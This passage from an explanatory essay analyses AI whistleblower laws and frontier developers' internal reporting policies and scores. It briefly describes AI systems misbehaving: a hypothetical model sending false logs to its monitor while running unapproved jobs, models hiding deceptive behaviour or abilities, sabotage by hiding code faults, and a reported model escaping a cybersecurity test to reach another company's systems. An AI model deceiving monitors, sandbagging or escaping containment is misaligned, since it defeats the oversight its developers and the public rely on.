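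There is good reason to leave the duty with the coach after she tells the lead, because he may have no duty of his own to notify anyone. The Act lists the only situations that trigger the duty, such as witnessing abuse, hearing about it from the child or the abuser, or seeing an image of it. Hearing about it from a colleague isn't on the list, so if her duty ended when she told him, there might be nobody with a duty to notify.

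A lead who deliberately tries to stop her could go to prison for up to seven years. But when the law was still a bill, Jackson and West (2025), writing for two safeguarding campaign groups, argued that this offence would do little in hostile organisations, where people rarely make explicit threats because everyone already knows to keep quiet.

The coach herself won't commit a crime by failing to report, though she could lose the right to work with children. The government explains in its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* that criminal penalties might frighten away volunteers. The Act also lets ministers exempt services that children need to use in confidence, since a child who knows that an adult must call the police may say nothing.

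### Why a simple handover isn't always enough

The seriousness of the harm explains some of this. A stalled report of child abuse can leave a child with the abuser for years, so preventing that is worth some duplicate calls. But seriousness can't explain why the company lawyer has to follow up a report about an accounting violation, while the clerk need do nothing more after reporting a payment that may come from a drug gang.

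Conflicts of interest explain more. The chief legal officer works alongside the executives whose figures he has to question, and a university administrator may care about the university's reputation. In its factsheet, the UK government cites the protection of people and institutions from reputational damage as a common reason earlier reports of abuse went nowhere. Banks have conflicts too, but UK law counters them by giving the nominated officer a duty backed by criminal penalties. Pennsylvania's old rule also put a legal duty on the person in charge, so a legal duty is not always enough to overcome the conflict.

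What the reporter has to judge also matters. The lawyer has to decide whether the company's response is good enough, which she has the training and often the access to do. She no longer has to assess the response if she reports to a committee that is independent of management and has the power to go to the regulator. The coach only has to find out whether the safeguarding lead made a call.

An engineer at an AI company could be in a much worse position than the lawyer. If she reports that a model behaves deceptively and hears that another team has fixed it, she may not have access to the new test results. Even with them, she might not be able to tell whether the model has improved or has just learned to hide the behaviour. She could more easily do what the coach does and check that someone has told an outside authority, but only if there is an authority whose job is to receive the report.

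## What do AI laws require of employees and of company channels?

The main AI laws (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act) require developers to report certain serious incidents to a public authority. None requires individual engineers to report to anyone, so they have no duty under these laws that an internal report could discharge. The law mostly gives engineers protection from retaliation, which they can miss out on by telling the wrong person or reporting the wrong kind of danger.

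Suppose an engineer at a large San Francisco developer finds that, outside any test, a model has been sending false logs to the software that monitors it while running jobs nobody approved. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), this is a critical safety incident if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer must report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million. The Act does not penalize the engineer for saying nothing, though she may be breaking her employer's rules.

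The Act's whistleblower section never gives employees a responsibility to report. An employee might think it does, because developers must notify certain employees of their "rights and responsibilities" under that section.

Her report could still have a legal effect, because the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. The Act doesn't define discovery, and a company might argue that it hadn't discovered something only one engineer knew. That argument would be hard to make once she had told the head of safety. Like the bank clerk's report, hers can leave someone else with a duty to act, but here the duty falls on the company, and no named officer risks prison for ignoring her.

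### Duties from other laws

SB 53 doesn't relieve anyone of duties under other laws. A lawyer at Google's parent company, Alphabet, who finds evidence of securities fraud must still follow the SEC's steps for reporting it, even if she has already used an AI safety channel. An engineer with a US security clearance may have to report some security matters under its terms. The federal crime of misprision of felony requires an act of concealment, so an employee wouldn't commit it just by keeping quiet.

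Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill planned by Representative Ro Khanna that would impose criminal penalties on AI company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards. As described, the bill wouldn't require employees to report colleagues who do either.

### Whom SB 53 protects

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, defined as those who have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some of its rules apply only to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

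California's general whistleblower statute already protected all employees of these companies if they reported a violation of law. SB 53 also gives "covered employees" the right to report some dangers even when no law has been broken. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

It isn't clear how many people that includes, and a court may have to decide. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), considers a broad and a narrow reading. Under the broad reading, anyone who works on information security could count, because a critical safety incident includes theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) if this causes loss of property. Under the narrow reading, the term might include only the members of the safety team who work on catastrophic risks.

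The Act defines "critical safety incident" twice. The definition in its whistleblower chapter includes thefts of model weights that cause only loss of property, while the one that governs the company's reports to the state requires death or bodily injury. So a security engineer might be a covered employee because her job is to prevent a kind of theft that her employer needn't report.

Developers must give covered employees a notice, either displayed at work or in writing once a year, which may help an employee tell whether she is covered. If it never reaches her, the company probably thinks she isn't, though a court could disagree.

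People outside the safety team notice dangers too, but the Institute for Law & AI gives some reasons not to overstate this criticism. Those who work on critical safety incidents are likely to be the best judges of them, and everyone else can still report violations of law, including several that SB 53 created. A large developer now breaks the law if it fails to comply with its own published safety framework or makes materially misleading statements about it. A product engineer who sees her company skip a test that the framework promises can therefore report a violation, even if her job has nothing to do with safety.

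I think this answers much, but not all, of the criticism. If the product engineer discovers a danger that the framework doesn't address, she has no violation to report. She also can't rely on a framework if she works for a smaller frontier developer, because only large ones must have one.

Contractors are in a weaker position because California's labour code protects employees. Someone who has worked full-time for one developer for years might persuade a court that she is an employee, but she'd be taking a risk. Outside testing organisations are in an even weaker position. Ganz and Koch write in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that legislators cut protections for them at the last minute. A developer can use a non-disclosure agreement to stop an outside tester from going to a regulator, which is a shame, because the tester has less reason than the developer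 to play down a bad result.

### What covered employees can report

A covered employee can report that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules, or that a catastrophic risk from its work creates "a specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety. The second kind of report is the important addition, but it depends on a demanding definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

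- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something else without it that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The Act excludes information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form. A fall in the developer's share price doesn't count as property damage.

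These conditions leave some strange gaps. A danger may not qualify if a model might kill hundreds of people in separate incidents over a year, or if a human criminal directs the model throughout a huge cyberattack. An engineer who expects a disaster to injure 40 people would apparently need to identify a larger danger, or a violation, to report instead.

Nobody can estimate these numbers well for a new kind of model. The engineer needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that her information shows such a danger, not proof that 51 people will be hurt. The Institute for Law & AI considers that test friendly to whistleblowers but worries that the high threshold will discourage people from reporting. That concern seems right to me, since she has to decide whether to risk her job before any court decides whether her belief was reasonable.

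Ganz and Koch, who both work for nonprofits concerned with AI risk, raise the more basic objection that the Act leaves employees with the moral burden of warning about specific dangers, because companies needn't report the details of a risk, or act on it, until somebody has been harmed. This is slightly overstated, because large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a model, and must send summaries of their assessments about internal use to the state, by default every three months. The engineer's deceptive model could also be a reportable incident before it hurts anyone. But if a company discovers after release that its model is very good at helping with bioweapons, the Act doesn't require it to report that danger to the state before harm occurs. An employee who knows about the danger may well feel that she has to decide whether to warn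 anyone.

### Whom they can tell

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a problem to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate, discover or correct it. She can go to any of these first. She can also use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline.

An employee's protection under the Act depends on whom she tells inside the company. Her manager is a safe choice, but a friend on the safety team may not be, unless he has authority to look into the problem. Even a compliance investigator with that authority might not count if he has no responsibility for critical safety incidents, because the Act requires such a colleague to be a covered employee too. The general statute protects reports to any employee with authority to investigate, but only if she is reporting a violation of law, not a danger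 that breaks no law.

SB 53 doesn't protect an employee's disclosures to the Office of Emergency Services, even though the office receives the company's incident reports. She could use the office's form for members of the public, but the office is required to review only companies' reports and may ignore hers. California's general whistleblower statute would protect her if she told the office about a legal violation. SB 53 doesn't expressly protect her if she goes to a journalist, even about an imminent danger.

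It is also uncertain what the Attorney General would do with her report. He can pass it to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but the Institute for Law & AI points out that he has no clear mandate to intervene if the company hasn't broken the law. The National Crime Agency can refuse consent to the bank clerk's payment, but SB 53 doesn't give any California agency a similar power to hold up a model.

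Ganz and Koch cite a survey in which every responding employee of a frontier developer had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. I wouldn't put much weight on the unanimous result, because Koch's organisation ran the survey and the number of respondents isn't given. Ganz and Koch also note that the Attorney General's office has said it is hiring an AI expert. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual, anonymised report on the disclosures he has reviewed from covered employees, which should make it clearer whether anyone uses this route.

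### The anonymous internal channel

Large frontier developers must also provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. The developer must send the reporting employee a monthly update on its investigation and response. It must share the disclosures and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

If the engineer accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the law exempts the company from having to share the report with that person, but it doesn't forbid anyone from doing so. It also doesn't stop the company from putting an executive in charge of the channel who might later be accused himself, although a court might decide that such a process wasn't reasonable.

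To report through the channel, the engineer needs only to believe "in good faith" that her information indicates a danger or violation, but to be protected from retaliation she needs reasonable cause. She could properly report an honest hunch, based on a few odd transcripts, that a model is hiding its abilities. But if the company identifies her and fires her, a court might decide that the transcripts gave her no reasonable cause, and she would have no retaliation claim under SB 53. The Act doesn't expressly bar the company from trying to identify her, and identifying her might not be hard if only a dozen people had seen the transcripts.

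This seems backwards, since early and uncertain warnings are among the most useful things an internal channel can collect. The Legislature could easily fix this by protecting every good-faith report made through the channel.

If she meets the reasonable-cause test, her legal position is fairly strong. She has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether her treatment would deter her colleagues from speaking up. If she wins, it can also make the company pay her legal fees. Her lawsuit is the main deterrent, because the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is very little for a company with revenue above $500 million.

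The section does not specify what the engineer must do if the monthly updates keep reporting that the investigation continues. She may go to the Attorney General, an option she has had since the first day.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. It has no whistleblower section like SB 53's, so employees must rely on the state's general labour law. But that law already protects contractors as well as employees, and covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. According to the Institute for Law & AI, significant harm to even one person can meet that standard.

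In New York, however, an employee who wants to go to the authorities must first make a good-faith effort to notify her employer to keep her protection. There are exceptions, such as when the danger is imminent and serious or when she reasonably believes that her supervisor would destroy the evidence. The internal report is a condition of her protection and doesn't end any duty. An engineer who moves from San Francisco to New York could easily miss this requirement.

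Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan's office groups it with the California and New York laws that a federal bill would replace. It would be surprising if Illinois alone required individual engineers to report concerns, but anyone who works there would need to check the text to be sure.

### Europe's free choice

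The EU's AI Act also puts its reporting duties on companies. Providers of general-purpose models that the Act classifies as posing systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. An employee doesn't become a provider just by working on a model.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has expressly applied the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. A researcher in Paris who thinks her employer has skipped a required risk assessment can therefore report it inside the company or directly to an authority, and the directive protects her either way if she has reasonable grounds to believe her information is true. Her employer has the same deadlines as any other for acknowledging her report and giving feedback. National authorities, too, generally have three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases.

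If an authority takes no appropriate action in that time, the directive also protects her if she goes public. She can go public sooner if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. The researcher may therefore choose whether to take an unanswered report further, whereas an American company lawyer would have a further duty to act.

The directive also protects contractors, former workers, and relatives who might suffer at work because of a whistleblower's report. SB 53 doesn't protect spouses, which matters because couples in the Bay Area often both work in AI, as the Institute for Law & AI notes.

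On the other hand, the Paris researcher's report has to concern a breach, while a covered employee in California can report a danger even if the company has broken no law. This difference may be smaller in practice, because the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A company that ignores a serious danger may therefore already be in breach.

The AI Office opened its own reporting tool in November 2025. The tool accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language, and its staff can send the reporter follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The directive's feedback deadlines apply to national authorities, so they may not bind the AI Office.

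Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might take their concerns to Europe if there is no expert body at home. This would be risky for our engineer in San Francisco. SB 53's protection doesn't obviously cover her if she reports to the EU's AI Office, because it is neither California's Attorney General nor a federal authority. An EU directive may not help her much in a dispute with a Californian employer either.

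#### What the Code of Practice adds

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that providers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, companies with the most powerful models should promote a healthy "risk culture". In the chapter's examples of such a culture, staff know how to raise concerns, say in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable doing so, and use the internal channels. The company acts appropriately on their reports and tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year. It also doesn't retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe is true.

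I like the survey and the question of whether the company acts on reports, because a company can have an excellent policy that nobody trusts. But these are examples of good practice. The code doesn't require any individual to report, and it doesn't specify when her responsibility ends.

### The federal bill

The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced one, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, in May 2025, with sponsors from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors, at companies of any size, who report one of the following:

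- a security failure that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology;
- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The danger doesn't need to threaten 50 people. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who saw this coming and warned the government. The bill would make her case much easier.

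Under California's SB 53, an employee who reports that her company has broken its own framework doesn't have to show that the harm would reach the catastrophic threshold. The claim that the law protects safety disclosures only above that threshold therefore goes a little too far. The original federal bill already covers contractors, so the claim that a later version added them is also mistaken.

The wording about failing to respond could leave some internal reports unprotected. If an engineer is the first to notice a danger and tells her manager the same morning, the company hasn't yet had a chance to fail to respond. A strict court might say that she hasn't reported a violation. She would have a stronger case a month later, after the company had ignored her. Congress could avoid this problem by protecting reports of the danger itself, as SB 53 does for catastrophic risks.

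Under the bill, an employee could report to her supervisor, to someone at the company with authority to deal with the problem, to a regulator or law-enforcement agency, or to any member of Congress, which SB 53's term "federal authority" might not cover. If her employer retaliated, she could complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could generally go to federal court if the Secretary hadn't decided within 180 days. She could get her job back with double the pay she had lost, and her employer couldn't use her contract to force the dispute into private arbitration. But the bill doesn't require companies to have an internal channel, and it imposes no duty to report, so it too creates no legal duty that an internal report could discharge.

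*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the responsible Senate committee in favour of the bill. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

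Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical text in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes lawmakers still trying to add chip export restrictions to that bill in November, so its final contents don't seem to have been settled by then. If neither the whistleblower bill nor the amendment passes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce the bill. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and has since won a seat in Congress, is a likely supporter, as Crowell & Moring list AI whistleblower protections among his proposals.

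A separate federal bill could weaken California employees' existing protections. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most powerful models, would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Many of the violations that California employees can now report are breaches of those state duties. They could report breaches of the federal rules instead, but their protection would then depend on how much those rules required. Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, proposed a version in November that would let more protective state laws stand.

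## How do AI developers' internal channels work?

None of these laws specifies when an engineer has done enough, so she has to look at her employer's policy. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published one. Neither OpenAI's policy nor the safety framework behind Anthropic's states that a report ends her responsibility. Google, Meta and xAI have published much less.

To see how the policies work, suppose a researcher studies whether models would sabotage their developer's work, for example by hiding faults in the code they write. Her company has just released a new model, and she can't find results for one sabotage evaluation. A colleague tells her that the team ran short of time and relied on the results for the previous model. She believes the company's safety framework required a new evaluation.

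### If she works at Anthropic

The framework would be Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP, 2026), a set of voluntary commitments about catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. It makes one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), responsible for carrying out the commitments. He also receives reports that the company has broken them, which makes him Anthropic's designated officer for this purpose.

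Her first difficulty is deciding whether Anthropic has broken a commitment. Version 3.4 of the policy requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and document capability and alignment evaluations for each model the report covers. It must also publicly analyse the risks of any new model that is significantly more capable than those it has analysed before. But the policy doesn't name the tests that every model has to take, and Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Publishing results for a test that nobody ran would plainly be a breach, but if the company admitted to relying on the previous model's results, she may only have found a decision she disagrees with.

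An Anthropic employee who notices a missing test can ask whether it was compulsory without making a formal complaint. Anthropic (2026) notes in its log of updates that a February 2026 revision to its separate policy on reporting noncompliance added a way for staff to make informal inquiries about possible violations. An informal conversation is not a "report" under the policy and doesn't start an investigation, much as a solicitor can consult a nominated officer without making a disclosure. But she might come away thinking she has told the company about the missing test, when nobody has to look into it. If she wants the company to act, it would help to put the word "report" in the subject line. If she makes a report to her manager, the manager must escalate it at once.

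#### Who receives her report

Anthropic has gradually given its staff more choice about whom to report to. In 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let staff notify the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) anonymously and mentioned no other recipient. The company first published its noncompliance policy that December. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports went to the RSO, then Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concerned the RSO's own behaviour. Karl Koch, one of the critics of SB 53, helps lead the Initiative, which is a nonprofit.

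The February revision added more channels. Under version 3.4 of the RSP, staff must now be able to choose between reporting to the RSO and reporting to at least one executive who doesn't answer to him. If a report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

The choice matters to our researcher because the RSO may have approved the release that worries her. He approves decisions to develop and release models, and he and the chief executive make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. He also makes judgement calls about what the policy means, so he could now decide that it never required the test. It isn't clear that her report would count as one about his conduct, since her complaint is about a missing test, so it may not go to a board member. She would be wiser to pick the other executive, although that person may well answer to the chief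 executive, who approves the same assessments.

She can also report anonymously through an outside platform, which AIWI identifies as NAVEX. The platform gives her a password so she can return to add evidence and answer questions.

#### What Anthropic does with it

Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms, and keep a record of the report and its findings. Every quarter it updates the board on reports of noncompliance, including those it has rejected. This makes it harder for the RSO to keep a report from the board by rejecting it. But the update could come three months after an employee files a report, and version 3.4 doesn't specify how much detail it must contain. The board hears promptly only if Anthropic decides that the report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk. In that case Anthropic may also tell the public, but it doesn't have to.

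She can't tell from version 3.4 when she will get an answer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gives Anthropic zero out of ten both for acknowledging reports within seven days and for giving feedback within three months. SB 53 entitles her to monthly updates if she is a covered employee and used the anonymous channel.

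Version 3.4 also doesn't state that an employee's responsibility ends when she reports a concern or when Anthropic finishes investigating it. It only commits Anthropic to maintaining a process that staff can use. It doesn't require them to report, so reporting doesn't discharge any duty under this document.

Someone else might find the missing test if she kept quiet. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Reports, and Anthropic has promised to have outsiders review, about once a year, whether it followed its main procedures. These reviewers check only procedure, so they might notice that a test was missing but wouldn't consider whether the release was a good idea.

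#### Going outside, and concerns that don't fit

The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic full marks for telling staff about external channels and their right to use them independently of the internal process. It gave zero for protecting people who responsibly go to the media after other channels fail. In Version 3.4, Anthropic does promise not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage employees from raising safety concerns in public. This is useful, but narrower than a promise not to punish someone for talking to a journalist.

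The noncompliance policy also covers only the RSP. AIWI called the policy partial because Anthropic handled other misconduct under policies it hadn't published. A researcher might believe a model is dangerous even though the company followed every step of the RSP, and it isn't obvious that "noncompliance" describes her concern. Anthropic has also made it easier to miss the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap without breaking the RSP, since it describes them as public goals and not as hard commitments.

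### If she works at OpenAI

OpenAI's current Raising Concerns Policy, dated 12 January 2026, applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company (OpenAI, 2026). It covers nearly every kind of workplace problem, divided into misconduct and AI safety concerns.

A skipped evaluation could be either an AI safety concern or misconduct. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, the company's counterpart to the RSP, as an AI safety concern. But it treats an intentional violation of its policies on safe testing as misconduct, along with any violation of law. So the category may depend on whether the team skipped the test on purpose, which the researcher may be unable to find out. It may also depend on whether she knows that California's SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to violate its own published framework.

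OpenAI handles the two kinds of report quite differently:

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| First step for the employee | Report it by whichever route she finds most comfortable | Usually discuss it with colleagues, though she can escalate at any time |
| Who handles it | An investigation team, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security | Compliance, with experts on the subject |
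| What they decide | Whether someone broke a law or policy | Whether the right people made the decision with enough information |
| Acknowledgement | OpenAI aims for two business days | No time stated |
| News of progress | Within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances | Notice when the review ends, with no date stated |
| Possible route to the board | Audit Committee | Safety and Security Committee |

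#### If OpenAI treats the report as misconduct

The researcher can report her concern to her manager, Compliance, HR, the legal team or the security investigators. She can also use the Integrity Line, an anonymous service that OpenAI (2026) says it introduced in April 2024. An investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a rule. He then takes his findings to the appropriate manager to decide the outcome and any discipline.

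OpenAI writes that it expects staff to report conduct that might violate its policies. If the first person an employee tells can't resolve the problem, that person is supposed to pass it to someone who can. This comes close to a handover, since OpenAI makes the recipient responsible for finding the right person and doesn't ask the employee to try again elsewhere. OpenAI never states that the employee has then done what company policy expects, though it would be natural for her to infer it.

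#### If OpenAI treats it as a safety concern

OpenAI prefers staff to discuss safety concerns first in the ordinary course of research and product launches, because people often need a lot of context to evaluate them. For example, an employee worried about a skipped test would probably start by asking the evaluation team why it didn't run the test. OpenAI also asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong."

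This advice is sensible up to a point, because a laboratory couldn't function if every disagreement became a complaint. But a thoroughly debated decision can still be wrong, and a researcher who is already nervous about speaking up might take the advice as a reason to drop the matter.

An employee who isn't satisfied can go to Compliance or use the Integrity Line. Compliance then works with experts to find out whether the right people made the decision with enough information. If they did, it may close the matter. Otherwise it can pass the concern to senior leadership, the company's Safety Advisory Group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

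Compliance could therefore close her case without anyone running the test. If the people responsible for the launch knew that the results were missing, discussed the risk and went ahead, Compliance might conclude that they had made a business decision properly, even if the Preparedness Framework required the test. OpenAI says that this review is not a formal investigation. Sending the concern to the Safety Advisory Group might not settle it either, because the company's leadership can override the group, according to the Future of Life Institute.

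Compliance will tell her when the review has finished. OpenAI warns that it may not resolve every concern "to the employee's complete satisfaction." The policy includes no right of appeal and no instruction to check whether anyone has since run the evaluation. Nothing in it ends her responsibility when the company's review ends.

#### Her protection, and the authorities

An OpenAI employee can report to an outside authority at any time without telling the company first. The policy mentions Congress and links to the California Attorney General's hotline, which she could use to report a breach of SB 53. An appendix for Europe explains the limited circumstances in which the law may protect people who go public. OpenAI distinguishes raising a concern from revealing trade secrets, which its confidentiality agreements still forbid except in legally protected disclosures.

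OpenAI bans retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, but defines good faith as a reasonable belief, so an honest hunch might not qualify. This recreates the gap between SB 53's test for using the channel and its test for protection. The policy also excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation. A company needs to be able to criticise the work of someone who has made a report, but a manager who wanted to punish her would probably call that performance management too. Her protection therefore depends heavily on who investigates her complaint.

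### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's (2024) earlier policy, published that October, would have given the researcher weaker grounds for a report. The three-page policy counted AI safety as a reportable matter only where someone had violated a law, regulation or company policy. Concerns about research plans or product launches went to the teams responsible for those subjects. So unless she could show that skipping the test broke a rule, her report might have gone to the people who skipped it. The current policy is a clear improvement because it lets Compliance review the matter and send it to the board.

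OpenAI also used to offer feedback only case by case, and only to people who gave their names. It now promises to tell even an anonymous reporter when a safety review has ended.

Other changes are less obviously improvements. In the 2024 policy, OpenAI told staff that they "have a responsibility to speak up" if they suspected misconduct. The new policy still has "responsibility" in a heading, but in the text below it OpenAI mostly asks people to raise concerns, and asks them to raise AI safety concerns when discussion hasn't dealt with the problem. The 2024 policy also prohibited staff from trying to identify anyone who used the Integrity Line anonymously. The main text of the new policy doesn't repeat that prohibition, though OpenAI says there that it can't access the metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter.

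The main text also no longer includes a request that employees not conduct their own investigations. This may help our researcher, who had to look for the results to find out that they were missing.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's new policy the most comprehensive from any frontier developer. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations about the old policy and judged that the new one wholly or partly addressed eight of them, though OpenAI said it was already revising the text. AIWI especially welcomed the new deadlines, but OpenAI states them only for misconduct reports.

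AIWI also found that the policy doesn't commit OpenAI to several things that SB 53 requires, including the monthly updates and the quarterly reports to directors, though OpenAI may do these things anyway. But the policy lets all OpenAI personnel use the anonymous channel, so our researcher wouldn't have to work out first whether she is a covered employee.

More generally, an employee may not be able to enforce any of these commitments. AIWI warns that internal policies don't usually create legal rights unless they do so explicitly, and that standard American employment contracts tend to preserve the company's discretion. If OpenAI missed its own 30-day target, an employee could complain but probably couldn't sue.

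### What the other developers publish

Google doesn't publish a separate whistleblowing policy for its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Its public general code of conduct lists where staff can take concerns and forbids retaliation. In response to a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey of developers, Google said that it acknowledges reports within seven days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90. If it misses a deadline, the employee may escalate both inside the company and to regulators or other outside parties.

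If that is accurate, Google has a better answer than Anthropic or OpenAI for the researcher who hears nothing back, because it accepts that she may take her concern elsewhere after a set date. But people outside Google can't read the policy, so they can't tell whether a skipped evaluation would qualify or what conditions apply.

Meta's public code of conduct refers to a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy, but the Future of Life Institute could not find a public copy of that policy in late 2025. For the 2026 edition, Meta said the policy was available to the people it covers. Meta was also developing a procedure for reports about AI risks, including noncompliance with its own safety framework. Staff would be able to report anonymously, and every report would eventually reach an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. It is good that senior people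 would see every report, but the Chief AI Officer might have approved the release that a report is about, and Meta's description doesn't mention another recipient for that case.

xAI has no public policy. It told the institute in 2025 that employees could report to a manager, HR, the legal department or an authority. Its policy explicitly covered only violations of laws and regulations, with no timelines for a response. On that description, our researcher couldn't use the policy merely because xAI had broken its own safety framework, and would have to argue that doing so was also illegal. SB 53 makes that argument much easier. xAI didn't answer the 2026 survey, so its policy may have changed.

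Mistral, the French developer, says it has a formal policy but doesn't publish it. Alibaba's code of ethics sends reports to a compliance officer. The institute found no public policy from two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

### The Future of Life Institute's scores

The institute has scored these policies twice, on 29 items in five groups: reporting channels, protection of the reporter, investigations, management of the system, and AI-specific provisions. It drew the general items from ISO and International Chamber of Commerce guidelines and the EU whistleblower directive. It gives each item zero to ten points, and gives zero when it has no information.

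*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the winter 2025 edition on 2 December, so that edition could not cover OpenAI's January policy or the one Anthropic published later in December. The summer 2026 edition includes evidence up to 3 June, so it covers Anthropic's revised reporting policy but not version 3.4 of the RSP.

| Developer | Main public document by mid-2026 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
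|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Policy on reporting RSP noncompliance | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Raising Concerns Policy | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | Code of conduct and harassment policy | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | None | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Alibaba and Mistral scored 0.5 in the summer, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero.

The differences among the top three are too small to mean much. In the summer, the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way reporting, although OpenAI's policy describes it and the institute had given the company ten points for it in the winter. Restoring those points would raise OpenAI's total to about 5.6. But the institute also gave OpenAI full marks for its deadlines, which appear only in the section on misconduct. If we restore the ten points but remove the credit for deadlines, to reflect how OpenAI treats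 a safety concern, the total is about 4.8.

The scores also depend heavily on what companies say about themselves. Google came first in the winter without publishing a separate policy, because the institute counts survey answers as well as public documents. It acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims. Meta's score more than doubled, with full marks for three of the four items on AI, while its procedure for AI risks was still in development. AIWI supported the institute's research on these policies, so the two organisations' assessments aren't entirely independent.

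Eight of the nine companies scored zero for a right to appeal against the outcome of an investigation, while Google scored five points. All nine scored zero for regularly measuring how well their reporting systems work, for example by tracking how long investigations take and whether people who report concerns suffer retaliation. According to AIWI, Anthropic promised in its December 2025 policy to monitor compliance and review it, but didn't explain what it would measure.

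The institute doesn't score Microsoft, but it names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as large companies that are open about their whistleblowing systems, and notes that such companies publish annual statistics. Similar figures from AI developers could show how many people reported a skipped evaluation and how often someone then ran it.

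## How do AI developers' channels compare with those of financial firms?

Banks must run an internal channel, and a regulator can check how they run it. This is their main advantage over AI developers, who write most of their own rules. Developers promise more on deadlines than banks are required to, and the banks' stricter rules haven't prevented some major failures.

### What a UK bank has to provide

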